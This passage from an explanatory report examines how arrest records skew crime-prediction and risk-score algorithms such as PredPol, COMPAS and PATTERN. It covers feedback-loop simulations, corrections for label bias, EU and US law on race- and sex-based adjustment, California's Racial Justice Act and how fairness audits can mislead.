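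The most concrete plan is to change the label for reoffending from new arrests to new convictions. The prison service began working on this with data scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, in September 2023. The National Institute of Justice thinks the change could reduce some of the differences between groups, but as of the 2024 review, it was unclear when the data would be ready. Using convictions would exclude arrests that prosecutors drop or courts reject, but it would still miss people who reoffend without being arrested.

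## Arrest records as a measure of crime

Developers train risk scores such as COMPAS and PATTERN on arrests and then test them against other arrests, so their tests can miss errors in how police record crime. To find those errors, researchers need a second measure of the same crime. They have one for drug use, because people report it in health surveys whether or not police have ever caught them.

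### Drug arrests in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used a 2011 national survey of drug use to check police records in Oakland, California. They built a synthetic population, a simulated list of residents that matches the census on traits such as age, race, income and home location. They used the survey to estimate the probability that a person with each combination of traits had used illegal drugs. They then added up these probabilities to estimate the number of users in each square of a city map.

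By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, with more users where more people lived. Drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

Lum and Isaac gave the police data to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police departments. The algorithm predicts more crime near past crimes, much as earthquakes tend to have aftershocks nearby. For each day of 2011, it flagged the map squares with the most predicted drug crime. Police who followed it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same for both groups. The algorithm produced this disparity from the locations of past drug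 crimes, without any information about race.

PredPol said it does not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. That is a fair defence of the product, but the company is also conceding that selective enforcement can skew drug arrest records.

Other critics objected that the estimates place drug use at people's homes, when it may happen elsewhere. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and that most drug use happens indoors. The estimates also apply national rates to Oakland and count users without measuring how often they use drugs. Dealing may well be concentrated in a few areas, which would explain part of the pattern. But these errors would have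 to be enormous to account for a 200-fold difference.

### How patrols affect later predictions

Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As the extra crimes entered the data, the algorithm predicted more and more crime in the flagged squares relative to the rest of the city. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed mathematically that such a loop can arise even if officers accurately record everything they find.

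The simplest model has one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a past incident, red for neighbourhood A and black for neighbourhood B.

1. Each day, the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the neighbourhood of that colour and puts the ball back.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that neighbourhood's true crime rate.
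3. If the officer finds one, the department adds a ball of the same colour. The other neighbourhood can't gain a ball that day, whatever happens there.

If the urn holds n(A) and n(B) balls and the true crime rates are λ(A) and λ(B), the chance that the next new ball is red is

n(A) × λ(A) / [n(A) × λ(A) + n(B) × λ(B)]

To learn the crime rates of neighbourhoods A and B, the department would need the probability that the next recorded incident comes from A to be λ(A) / [λ(A) + λ(B)], where λ is a neighbourhood's crime rate. But that probability also depends on how many incidents each neighbourhood already has on record. If the two crime rates are equal, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on the incidents recorded at the start. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer ends up going only to the neighbourhood with 11%.

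Ensign and colleagues correct the bias by discarding some of the incidents that patrols discover, including a larger share of those from places where police go more often. Suppose an officer spends 90% of days in area A and 10% in area B, and both have the same crime rate. Out of 100 discovered incidents, about 90 will come from A and 10 from B. The department discards 90% of those from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves nine from each.

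They tested the correction on the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug incidents. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the area with more incidents. The urn model sent all of them there without the correction and close to 56.7% with it. The correction also moved the predictions of PredPol's algorithm closer to the right split, although they still varied a lot from run to run. Because the correction changes only the software's input data, a police department could use it without the vendor's help. But it assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in one neighbourhood, the correction leaves that difference in the data.

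Residents' reports weaken the loop because residents can report crimes wherever officers are. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, suppose these reports are accurate and count as much as patrol discoveries. The formula in the paper then sends 53.6% of patrols to the neighbourhood with more crime, when 52.4% would be right. The danger of a runaway loop is therefore greater for offences such as drug possession, which rarely have a victim who calls the police. For crime in general, victims and witnesses make about 80% of reports and police at the scene make only 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

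Police can also create a feedback loop without prediction software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight settings. It compared PredPol's algorithm with two versions of traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers where past crimes were densest. All three methods produced feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm divided officers most equally between Black and white neighbourhoods in five of the eight settings, but its bias grew faster. In some settings, the loop sent more officers to white neighbourhoods.

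These results do not show whether Baltimore's records are skewed, because the simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes and assumes that residents everywhere report 40% of them. A Los Angeles field study by PredPol's founders has a similar limit. They found about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots (The Markup, 2021). If the analysts relied on the same skewed records, both methods could have the same bias.

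### Victim reports instead of arrests

An obvious fix is to train on crimes that victims report. Companies that sell prediction software say they already do this for property and violent crime. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field trial in Pittsburgh, focused on serious violent offences partly because reports of them depend less on police presence. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so the patrols could have added very few arrests to the data.

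Victims are more likely to call the police in some areas than in others. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) examines the consequences using a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. The share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts.

The team simulated six years of crime to match the survey, then removed unreported crimes according to each district's reporting rate. They trained an algorithm like PredPol's on the remaining crimes and used it to choose 50 hot spots a day, each one square kilometre. The district of Usaquén had the highest share of crime victims and the lowest reporting rate, and the algorithm gave it only 20% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where victims reported 28% of crimes, got 26% too many. On average,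 a square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the algorithm would select it. The simulation had no patrols, so feedback did not cause these errors.

Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate gave many districts about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong places. Suppose two squares each have ten crimes and residents report 20% of them. By chance, police might hear about four crimes in one square and none in the other. Dividing by 0.2 then gives estimates of 20 and zero. Akpinar and colleagues say a full correction would need separate surveys in hundreds of small areas.

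It is also hard to guess which way reporting is skewed. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which police learned of 44% of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. A developer who assumed that Black victims report less often would have corrected these data in the wrong direction.

A more modest use of crime records is to look for places where reporting seems unusual. The method in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) finds areas with similar crime records and flags any whose reporting pattern differs from the others, but it does not estimate the missing crime. A city could use it to decide where to run a survey. If residents of all the similar areas distrust the police equally, however, it will flag none of them.

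### Arrests for violent crime

Researchers often test risk scores on arrests for violence because police have less discretion over whether to make them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The table shows the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

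| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

The skew in robbery and assault arrests is the opposite of the skew in Oakland's drug arrests. If these figures are right, a model that treats arrests as offences will underestimate robbery and assault by Black people relative to white people.

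Much of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. A risk score trained on data from all of Tennessee would therefore tend to underestimate reoffending in Memphis.

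Fogliato and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for low arrest rates in places like Memphis. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data can't separate these explanations, and the data cover only crimes known to police. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. Some police agencies may also have left out incidents that did not lead to an arrest.

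When the team adjusted for the details of each crime, the size and sometimes the direction of the link between race and arrest varied with the cases they included. No single correction for race would therefore work everywhere. Lowering every Black defendant's score to offset heavy policing might be right for drug offences but wrong for robbery. A score that predicts any new arrest, such as PATTERN's general scale, combines these errors.

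### When leaving out a feature helps

A developer who can't get a better label can still choose the model's features more carefully. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that including every available feature can make predictions of the true outcome worse, contrary to common advice, which assumes that training will ignore whatever doesn't help.

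Let Y be the true outcome, such as a new offence, and Y′ the recorded label, such as a new arrest. X stands for the features already in the model, and Z is a feature that the developer might add. The rule is to leave out Z if

Cov(Y′, Z | X) and Cov(Y, Z | X) have opposite signs on average

Covariance (Cov) here is measured among people with the same X. It is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. So if people with the same criminal history are more likely to be arrested in one neighbourhood but less likely to offend there, the developer should leave neighbourhood out of the model's inputs. The proof assumes that the prediction changes in a straight line with Z.

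In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each have 100 people. In each one, the same 50 people offend every year and the other 50 never do. Police catch 60% of offenders each year in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and 20% in the other. The table tracks the people with no arrest in the first year.

| | Heavily patrolled | Lightly patrolled |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest in year 1 | 70 | 90 |
| Offend in year 2 | 20 (29%) | 40 (44%) |
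| Arrested in year 2 | 12 (17%) | 8 (9%) |

A clean record is better evidence of good behaviour where police catch most offenders. People with clean records in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood are therefore less likely to offend than those in the less patrolled one, but more likely to be arrested. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input ranks the two groups in the wrong order, while a model without that input gives them all the same score.

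Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two models using 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. Both predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, and one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knew who had reoffended, so the team simulated it under a range of assumptions. The model without the district did better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests, while the model with the district did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The choice of model therefore depends on which assumption is true of the county, and the simulation can't determine that.

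Their medical example is stronger evidence because the data include the true outcome. Some American health systems use predicted costs to choose patients for extra care, although Black patients tend to have lower costs than equally sick white patients because they have less access to treatment. The team trained one model on 150 features and another on 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. Both predicted future costs. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients. (To protect privacy, the data were a synthetic version of real patient records.)

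The rule misses some harmful features. In the paper's mathematical model of arrests, with the other links set to 0.4, neighbourhood meets the rule only if the correlation between policing and offending is below about 0.09. But the paper's formulas imply that leaving neighbourhood out reduces error if the correlation is below about 0.38. Leaving it out also doesn't correct a person's criminal history, which still counts arrests instead of offences. If label errors are random and unrelated to any feature, however, more information does help.

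Two papers from 2026 address the problem with COMPAS. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* reports that a standard model increased the racial bias in its training data by 10.66 percentage points, or about a fifth, so a model can add to a skew as well as copy it. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* proposes a test of whether a score predicts something it shouldn't, such as being under 25, better than it predicts rearrest. Failing this test would be a reason to distrust a score, but the test does not establish that arrests measure crime well, and the paper calls their use debatable.

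### Estimating the hidden outcome

Existing corrections for label bias rely on simplifying assumptions, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, make those assumptions explicit. They treat the true outcome as an unknown quantity and model how it produces the record. Their model of arrests has two main parts:

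offending = β × policing + individual variation

arrests = α × policing + γ × offending + random variation

Here β is the link between a neighbourhood's level of policing and its offending, α is the effect of policing on arrests when offending is the same, and γ is the effect of offending on arrests. The model is Bayesian, meaning the researcher starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and uses the data to narrow it.

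Arrest data can't narrow the range of every parameter. Arrest records show the overall link between policing and arrests, α + β × γ. If that is 0.48, α could be 0.4, with β at 0.2 and γ at 0.4. But α could also be 0.48 with β at zero, which would mean that offending is unrelated to policing. More arrest data won't distinguish between these cases, so the researcher has to supply narrow priors for β and γ from another source.

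Mikhaeil and colleagues tested the model on simulated data, using priors centred on the true values. It predicted offending almost as well as a model trained on the true outcomes, and better than ordinary models, whether or not they included neighbourhood as an input. Its errors were also unrelated to the level of policing. So neighbourhood can be useful if the model accounts for its effect on arrests. Wrong values for β or γ made the predictions worse, and a wrong β also made the errors vary with policing.

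The researchers had better information in a test on diabetes. Earlier research had found that 29% of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. They used these figures to set the model's assumptions and trained it only on diagnoses. Blood tests then showed that it predicted diabetes more accurately than ordinary models for both groups.

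Courts have no direct test for whether someone has committed a crime. Victim surveys don't identify offenders, and Fogliato and colleagues note that most data on self-reported offending come from young people in a few places. Mikhaeil and colleagues accept that predictions of crime from arrests will always depend on assumptions about crime. A developer can at least rerun the model with other plausible values of β and γ. If changing β moves a defendant from low to high risk, the arrest data alone can't justify either rating.

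## What the law allows when a model is corrected by race or sex

An auditor can't check whether a model makes more mistakes about one racial group without knowing who belongs to it. Most corrections need the same information, and some deliberately treat groups differently. Privacy and anti-discrimination law restrict both audits and corrections. European law now lets developers use sensitive data to find and fix bias, under strict conditions. In the United States, public bodies can measure racial gaps, but they would probably violate the Constitution by setting a different cut-off for each race to close them.

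### Testing, training and deciding

What the law allows depends heavily on when someone uses the group data. An auditor who sorts past cases by race and compares the errors doesn't change how anyone is treated. A developer who reweighs training cases uses the race of past defendants, but the finished model may not need a new defendant's race. If each race has a separate cut-off, a court has to know each new defendant's race, and the result can depend on it.

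| Use of group data | Needs the group of past defendants | Needs the group of each new defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing error rates | Yes | No |
| Reweighing or group-robust training | Yes | No, unless group is also an input |
| Separate cut-offs | Yes, to set them | Yes |

In the earlier example of separate cut-offs, people with a score of 60% counted as high risk only if they belonged to group b. Any of them could truthfully tell a judge that the result would have been different if they had belonged to the other group. Nobody could make that complaint about a reweighed model that uses only the charge, because it gives everyone with the same charge the same prediction.

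### The European Union's rules on training data

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. *Article 10*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the current rules for their data. Developers must state what they assume the data measure, look for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps against them. They must pay particular attention to cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

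The duty to state assumptions suits arrest records. A developer who treats rearrest as reoffending would have to write that down, and a regulator could question it. But Article 10 does not specify a measure of fairness or how large a gap is acceptable. Technical standards could fill in some of this detail, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was ready.

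Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing for the police whether a person will reoffend and helping a judicial authority interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The Act bans predictions of a person's offending based solely on profiling or personality traits. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk categories in May 2026, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The table shows examples from two pages of the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, *Law Enforcement* and *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

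| Tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Reoffending score for a criminal court, prison or probation officer | Yes |
| Program that drafts a judge's reasoning | Yes |
| Program that picks precedents by analysing the facts of a case | Yes |
| Keyword search of case law | No |
| Forecast of where burglaries will happen | No |
| Program that links police reports of similar crimes | No |
| Program that removes names from judgments | No |

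These categories leave out some tools that a skewed record can badly distort. Forecasts of where crime will happen are exempt if they don't identify individuals, although the Oakland simulation showed how such a forecast can send police back to the same neighbourhoods. A law firm's program for predicting a client's chances in court also seems to be exempt, because the list covers only tools used by or for judicial authorities, or used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution.

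These data duties do not yet apply to court or police tools. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that bought a risk score in 2026 could therefore use it for almost four years before these rules applied.

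### Sensitive data for finding and fixing bias

EU data protection law forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, with some exceptions. These categories include racial or ethnic origin and religious beliefs, but not sex. A developer can therefore compare a model's errors for men and women under the ordinary privacy rules, but needs an exception to compare its errors across ethnic groups.

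Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed only developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data, such as race, to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI replaced it with a broader exception, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of all other AI systems. The Commission had wanted to relax the test for using this data from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the stricter test, the National Law Review reported, and lawmakers restored it, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

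To use the exception, an organisation must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to correct the bias. It must restrict access to the data, protect them with measures such as pseudonyms, and record why it needed them. It may not pass the data to anyone else, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

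Article 4a already applies, so in late 2026 the developer of a bail tool may use ethnicity data to look for bias, although the Act won't require developers to look for it until December 2027. Some of the conditions could hinder good testing. A gap can return or grow after a correction, as PATTERN's overestimate of Black men's risk grew between reviews. A developer who had deleted the data would then need to collect them again. The ban on sharing also seems to stop developers from giving the data to outside researchers for an independent check.

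The duty to delete suggests that lawmakers had testing and training in mind. A court that used a separate cut-off for each ethnic group would need every new defendant's ethnicity for as long as it used the tool. Article 4a does not directly address this ongoing use, and the court would also have to comply with EU anti-discrimination law.

### Race and the US Constitution

The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone "the equal protection of the laws". If a state treats people differently by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that it has a compelling interest and that its use of race is narrowly tailored to that interest. The federal government must meet the same standard, and both must meet it even when they aim to help a disadvantaged group.

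In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which rejected race-conscious university admissions, the Supreme Court said its precedents outside higher education had accepted only two reasons for a government to treat people differently by race: to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and to prevent imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. General evidence that police arrest Black people too often would probably not be enough to justify race-specific cut-offs.

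Narrow tailoring would be difficult too, because no single adjustment for race would suit both drug and robbery arrests, which seem to be skewed in opposite directions. Congress has banned this kind of adjustment in employment since 1991. Employers may not adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex.

Testing a model by race is legally much safer than correcting it by race, and the law sometimes requires such testing. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Canada's Supreme Court held that the prison service had broken a statutory duty to keep accurate information, but it did not ban the service's risk tools. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* explains that the service had used the tools on Indigenous prisoners without taking reasonable steps to check that they worked for that group.

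The law is least settled on corrections made during training. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia school board's new rules for admission to a selective public school. The board wanted a more diverse intake, but its rules did not use any applicant's race. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. Removing features that carry racial disparities from a risk score, as the Justice Department did with two features of PATTERN, looks similar. Reweighing is harder to defend because the developer calculates the weights from each person's race, even though the finished model never uses race.

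### State v. Loomis and the use of sex

American courts are more tolerant of distinctions by sex than by race. A government has to show that the distinction is substantially related to an important aim, which is a lower standard than strict scrutiny. Accurate statistics may still not be enough. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. Its figures showed that about 2% of young men and 0.2% of young women had been arrested for drunk driving, but the Supreme Court struck down the law.

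*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, which does not use race but has separate norms for men and women. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. The judge cited his high COMPAS scores in sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using sex in the score violated his right to due process.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so taking sex into account made the score more accurate and did not serve a discriminatory purpose. It added that Loomis had not shown the judge relied on his sex. But Loomis had not made an equal protection claim, so the court did not decide whether separate norms for men and women would survive one.

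The court also ruled that judges who use COMPAS cannot let the score determine the sentence and must give reasons independent of the score. Reports to the judge must include a warning about the tool's limits, including possible bias. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case.

In its 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice was less willing to accept accuracy as a justification. It struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different prices when statistics supported the difference. The result might differ for a score that affects whether someone goes to prison.

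### The federal retreat from disparate-impact rules

Disparate-impact rules can make a practice unlawful if it burdens one group more than another without enough justification, even if nobody intended the disparity. These rules give public bodies a reason to look for disparities in their software and to replace a tool when a less harmful one would work just as well.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact rules low priority in enforcement and to begin repealing some of them. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations it funds, which include many police departments and courts. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred private citizens from suing under those rules, so the main loss was federal enforcement.

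After the change, a police department that finds an unintended racial gap in its software faces less risk of federal enforcement if it does nothing, while a correction that uses race still carries a legal risk. The change did not outlaw audits or repeal state laws.

### Is the correction itself discrimination?

One argument against setting different score thresholds by race is that the Constitution protects individuals. If a court jails a defendant with a score of 60% but would have released someone of another race with the same score, he has lost his freedom because of his race, even if the different thresholds equalize the two groups' error rates.

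A defender of the correction can reply that equal scores do not always mean equal risk, as PATTERN's results for Black and white men showed. A court that treats such scores alike treats a lower-risk man as if his risk were higher. On this view, adjusting the score corrects a faulty instrument, much as separate norms for women do. White defendants also have no obvious right to keep an error that favours them.

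This is a good argument for calibration, but it does not support every correction. Equalizing false positive rates can require treating people with the same true risk differently. Following the accuracy argument on PATTERN's general scale would also mean raising Native American men's scores because of their race, which many of the argument's supporters would dislike. And if rearrest is a skewed measure of crime, calibrating to it could build that skew into the adjustment.

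Race-specific adjustment is easiest to defend when an independent measure shows how inaccurate the record is for a group. Even then, American courts would probably apply strict scrutiny because the government would be using race, even if doing so made the model more accurate. Dropping a misleading feature or finding a better label avoids most of this legal risk.

### California's Racial Justice Act

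California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 also lets defendants challenge charges, convictions and sentences affected by racial bias. A statistical claim under the Act depends on knowing a suspect's race, which the state's race-blind charging law initially hides from prosecutors.

The Act rejects the approach of *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man whom Georgia had sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. The study found, after adjustment for other factors, that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The US Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the study did not prove that anyone had intentionally discriminated against McCleskey.

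A Californian defendant doesn't have to prove intent. The defendant can show that a judge, lawyer, police officer, expert witness or juror in the case displayed racial bias. The defendant can also use statistics to show that prosecutors in the county sought or obtained more serious charges or convictions, or that courts imposed harsher sentences, for people of the defendant's race than for others in a similar position. The defendant must first present facts showing a "substantial likelihood" of a violation, then prove the claim at a hearing, and can ask for the prosecution's data. The prosecution can answer a statistical claim with race-neutral reasons for the difference.

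If the claim succeeds before judgment, the court can declare a mistrial, reduce the charges or dismiss an enhancement (an addition to the sentence, such as one for using a gun). After judgment, it can cancel the conviction and order new proceedings, reduce the conviction to a lesser offence, or impose a new sentence no longer than the old one. A finding of a violation also rules out the death penalty.

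*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) reports that a state committee found only three cases in which a trial court had decided a defendant's statistical claim after a hearing. In two of them, the court rejected the expert's method and criticised the defence for not giving examples of people who had faced different charges for similar conduct.

### AI-written evidence for these claims

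Komarla founded Redo.io, a non-profit whose free platform holds 95,000 Californian prison records. A lawyer chooses a county, an offence and a comparison group. Ordinary software calculates the statistics because language models often get such calculations wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then writes a report explaining the results.

Suppose 30 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 white defendants with similar cases received a gun enhancement. The relative risk is 30% / 20% = 1.5. The odds ratio is (30 × 80) / (70 × 20) = 1.71. The platform also runs a chi-square test, which measures how surprising the gap would be if race and the enhancement were unrelated:

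χ² = N(AD − BC)² / [(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)]

A and B are the numbers of Black defendants with and without the enhancement, C and D are the numbers of white defendants with and without it, and N is the total. χ² is 2.67, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. With ten times as many people in every cell, the relative risk and odds ratio would be the same, but χ² would be 26.7. A good report therefore has to explain how the sample size affects the result.

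GPT-5-mini was worst at explaining sample size. In 30 test reports, human evaluators with university training in statistics gave it about 0.6 out of 1 for this, compared with 0.84 for explaining p-values and 0.76 overall. In a second evaluation, GPT-5-mini did the scoring and gave 0.71 overall. Komarla concludes that the tool can speed up early filings but that a lawyer has to review the reports. The study did not test whether lawyers understood the reports or judges accepted them.

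The reports scored a perfect 1 for attributing disparities to systemic factors and not to a group's inherent criminality. But the prompt had told the model to do this, so the score measures how well it followed that instruction. The cause of a sentencing gap can't be determined from the gap alone, and a prosecutor could object that the software gives the same explanation whatever the data show.

The records are also incomplete, which is another case of selective labels. They exclude misdemeanours, charges that did not lead to conviction, and sentences that did not involve prison. If judges gave white robbers probation and sent similar Black robbers to prison, the white robbers would be missing from the comparison.

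A lawyer can also quickly try many definitions of a "similar" defendant. If there is no real disparity and the lawyer runs 20 independent comparisons, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Courts could reduce this problem by requiring lawyers to disclose every comparison they ran.

Prior convictions are harder to handle. If a lawyer ignores them, the prosecution can argue that the defendants weren't in similar positions. If the lawyer compares only defendants with the same number of convictions, the comparison can hide bias in the arrests and charges that led to them. The Act doesn't specify which factors to control for, so judges will have to settle this as cases reach them.

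## When a correction can undo a skewed record

A developer who wants to make a model's outputs more even needs a standard to measure evenness against. In some of the earlier cases, that standard came from the same record the correction was meant to fix.

| Case | What the team changed | What "even" meant | Did the yardstick come from the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail decisions in India | Names, in a test only | Same prediction for a Hindu and a Muslim name | No, but the facts and charges did |
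| Invented Indian cases | Training data | Same answer for every identity, and the correct one | No, the researchers wrote the answers |
| Legal word vectors | The vectors | Crime words equally close to "he" and "she" | No |
| Complaints to the Strasbourg court | Training penalty | Similar predictions and error rates across groups of documents | Yes for error rates, which used the recorded complaints |
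| Four courts' decisions | Training weights and penalties | Equal accuracy | Yes |
| Charging in California | Police reports | Race hard to guess from the text | No, but police wrote the text |
| General-purpose language models | Prompts and answers | Similar answers whatever the dialect, race or sex | No |
| Criminal risk scores | Cut-offs and features | Equal error rates, or equal risk at the same score | Yes, new arrests |
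| Drug patrols in Oakland | Incidents fed to the software | Patrols in proportion to drug use | No, a health survey |

Of these teams, only the Oakland researchers compared a corrected output with a separate measure of what real people had done.

### Two explanations for the same arrests

Suppose police record offences by 24% of the people in group a and 12% of those in group b. Perhaps 30% of each group offended, and police detected 80% of the offenders in group a but only 40% in group b. It may also be that 24% and 12% offended, and police detected them all. True rates of 28% and 20%, with detection rates of 86% and 60%, could produce about the same record. More arrest data can't show which explanation is right, because all three would lead to nearly the same arrests.

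The choice matters when someone audits a model. Assume that 30% of each group offended, that each group has 1,000 people, and that a model flags 70% of offenders and 10% of everyone else in both groups. Measured against the truth, this model passes all four of the usual fairness tests. But the auditor has only the police record:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People with a recorded offence | 240 | 120 |
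| Flagged, with a recorded offence | 168 (70%) | 84 (70%) |
| People without a recorded offence | 760 | 880 |
| Flagged, without a recorded offence | 112 (14.7%) | 196 (22.3%) |

The measured true positive rates are equal because, in this example, police were just as likely to miss an offender whom the model flags as one whom it doesn't. The false positive rates differ because the people without a recorded offence include the offenders whom police missed, 60 in group a and 180 in group b. The model correctly flags 70% of these missed offenders, so 126 of the 196 apparent false positives in group b are offenders, compared with 42 of the 112 in group a.

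An auditor who trusted the record would think the model was unfair to group b. Suppose the developer then equalises the error rates, keeping both true positive rates at 70%. The model can't easily become more accurate for group b, so the developer makes it less accurate for group a by replacing some predictions with random ones until group a's measured false positive rate is also 22.3%. The true false positive rate in group a rises from 10% to 18.2%. The model now flags 57 more innocent people in group a, which police already watch more closely.

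Calibrating to the record would also be a mistake. Of the people the model flags, 75% in each group are actually offenders, but only 60% in group a and 30% in group b are recorded as offenders. A developer would therefore lower group b's scores even though the model's flags are equally accurate for both groups.

If police detected every offender, however, the same table would be accurate. The model would wrongly flag 22.3% of the innocent people in group b and 14.7% of those in group a, and there would be a good case for correcting it.

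The auditor could use a trustworthy survey to determine which explanation is right. If the survey showed that 30% of each group had offended, the auditor would know that 180 offenders in group b were missing from the record. Assuming the model flags them at the same 70% rate as the recorded offenders, 126 of the apparent false positives are correct flags. That leaves 70 mistakes among 700 innocent people, a false positive rate of 10%. The auditor can calculate this rate without identifying the missing offenders.

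Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, found a similar effect in synthetic health data. Their model predicted patients' medical spending, which understates the needs of Black patients. Among patients with the same score, white patients had higher spending. Adding race to the model closed that gap at the score where patients start to qualify for extra care. But Black patients already had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, and adding race widened this gap. The correction made the model fairer as measured by spending, but less fair as measured by chronic conditions, which reflect need better. The team could detect this only because the data included chronic conditions, and they say their approach needs at least one unbiased measure.

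### What a fairness measure assumes

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker would like to use from the measurements that stand in for them. For a score that predicts reoffending, one such quality is a person's propensity to commit crime, and a possible measurement is a family history of crime. Nobody can observe the propensity directly, so a claim that the score is fair depends on an assumption about how the measurement relates to the propensity.

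Friedler and colleagues call the two earlier assumptions about gaps between groups "what you see is what you get" (the measurements closely match the qualities being measured) and "we're all equal" (the groups have similar qualities for the task at hand). They define fairness as similar treatment for people who are truly similar, and show that guaranteeing it requires the "what you see is what you get" assumption. Methods that remove disparities between groups rely on "we're all equal". Friedler and colleagues argue that almost all fairness methods make such assumptions without stating them.

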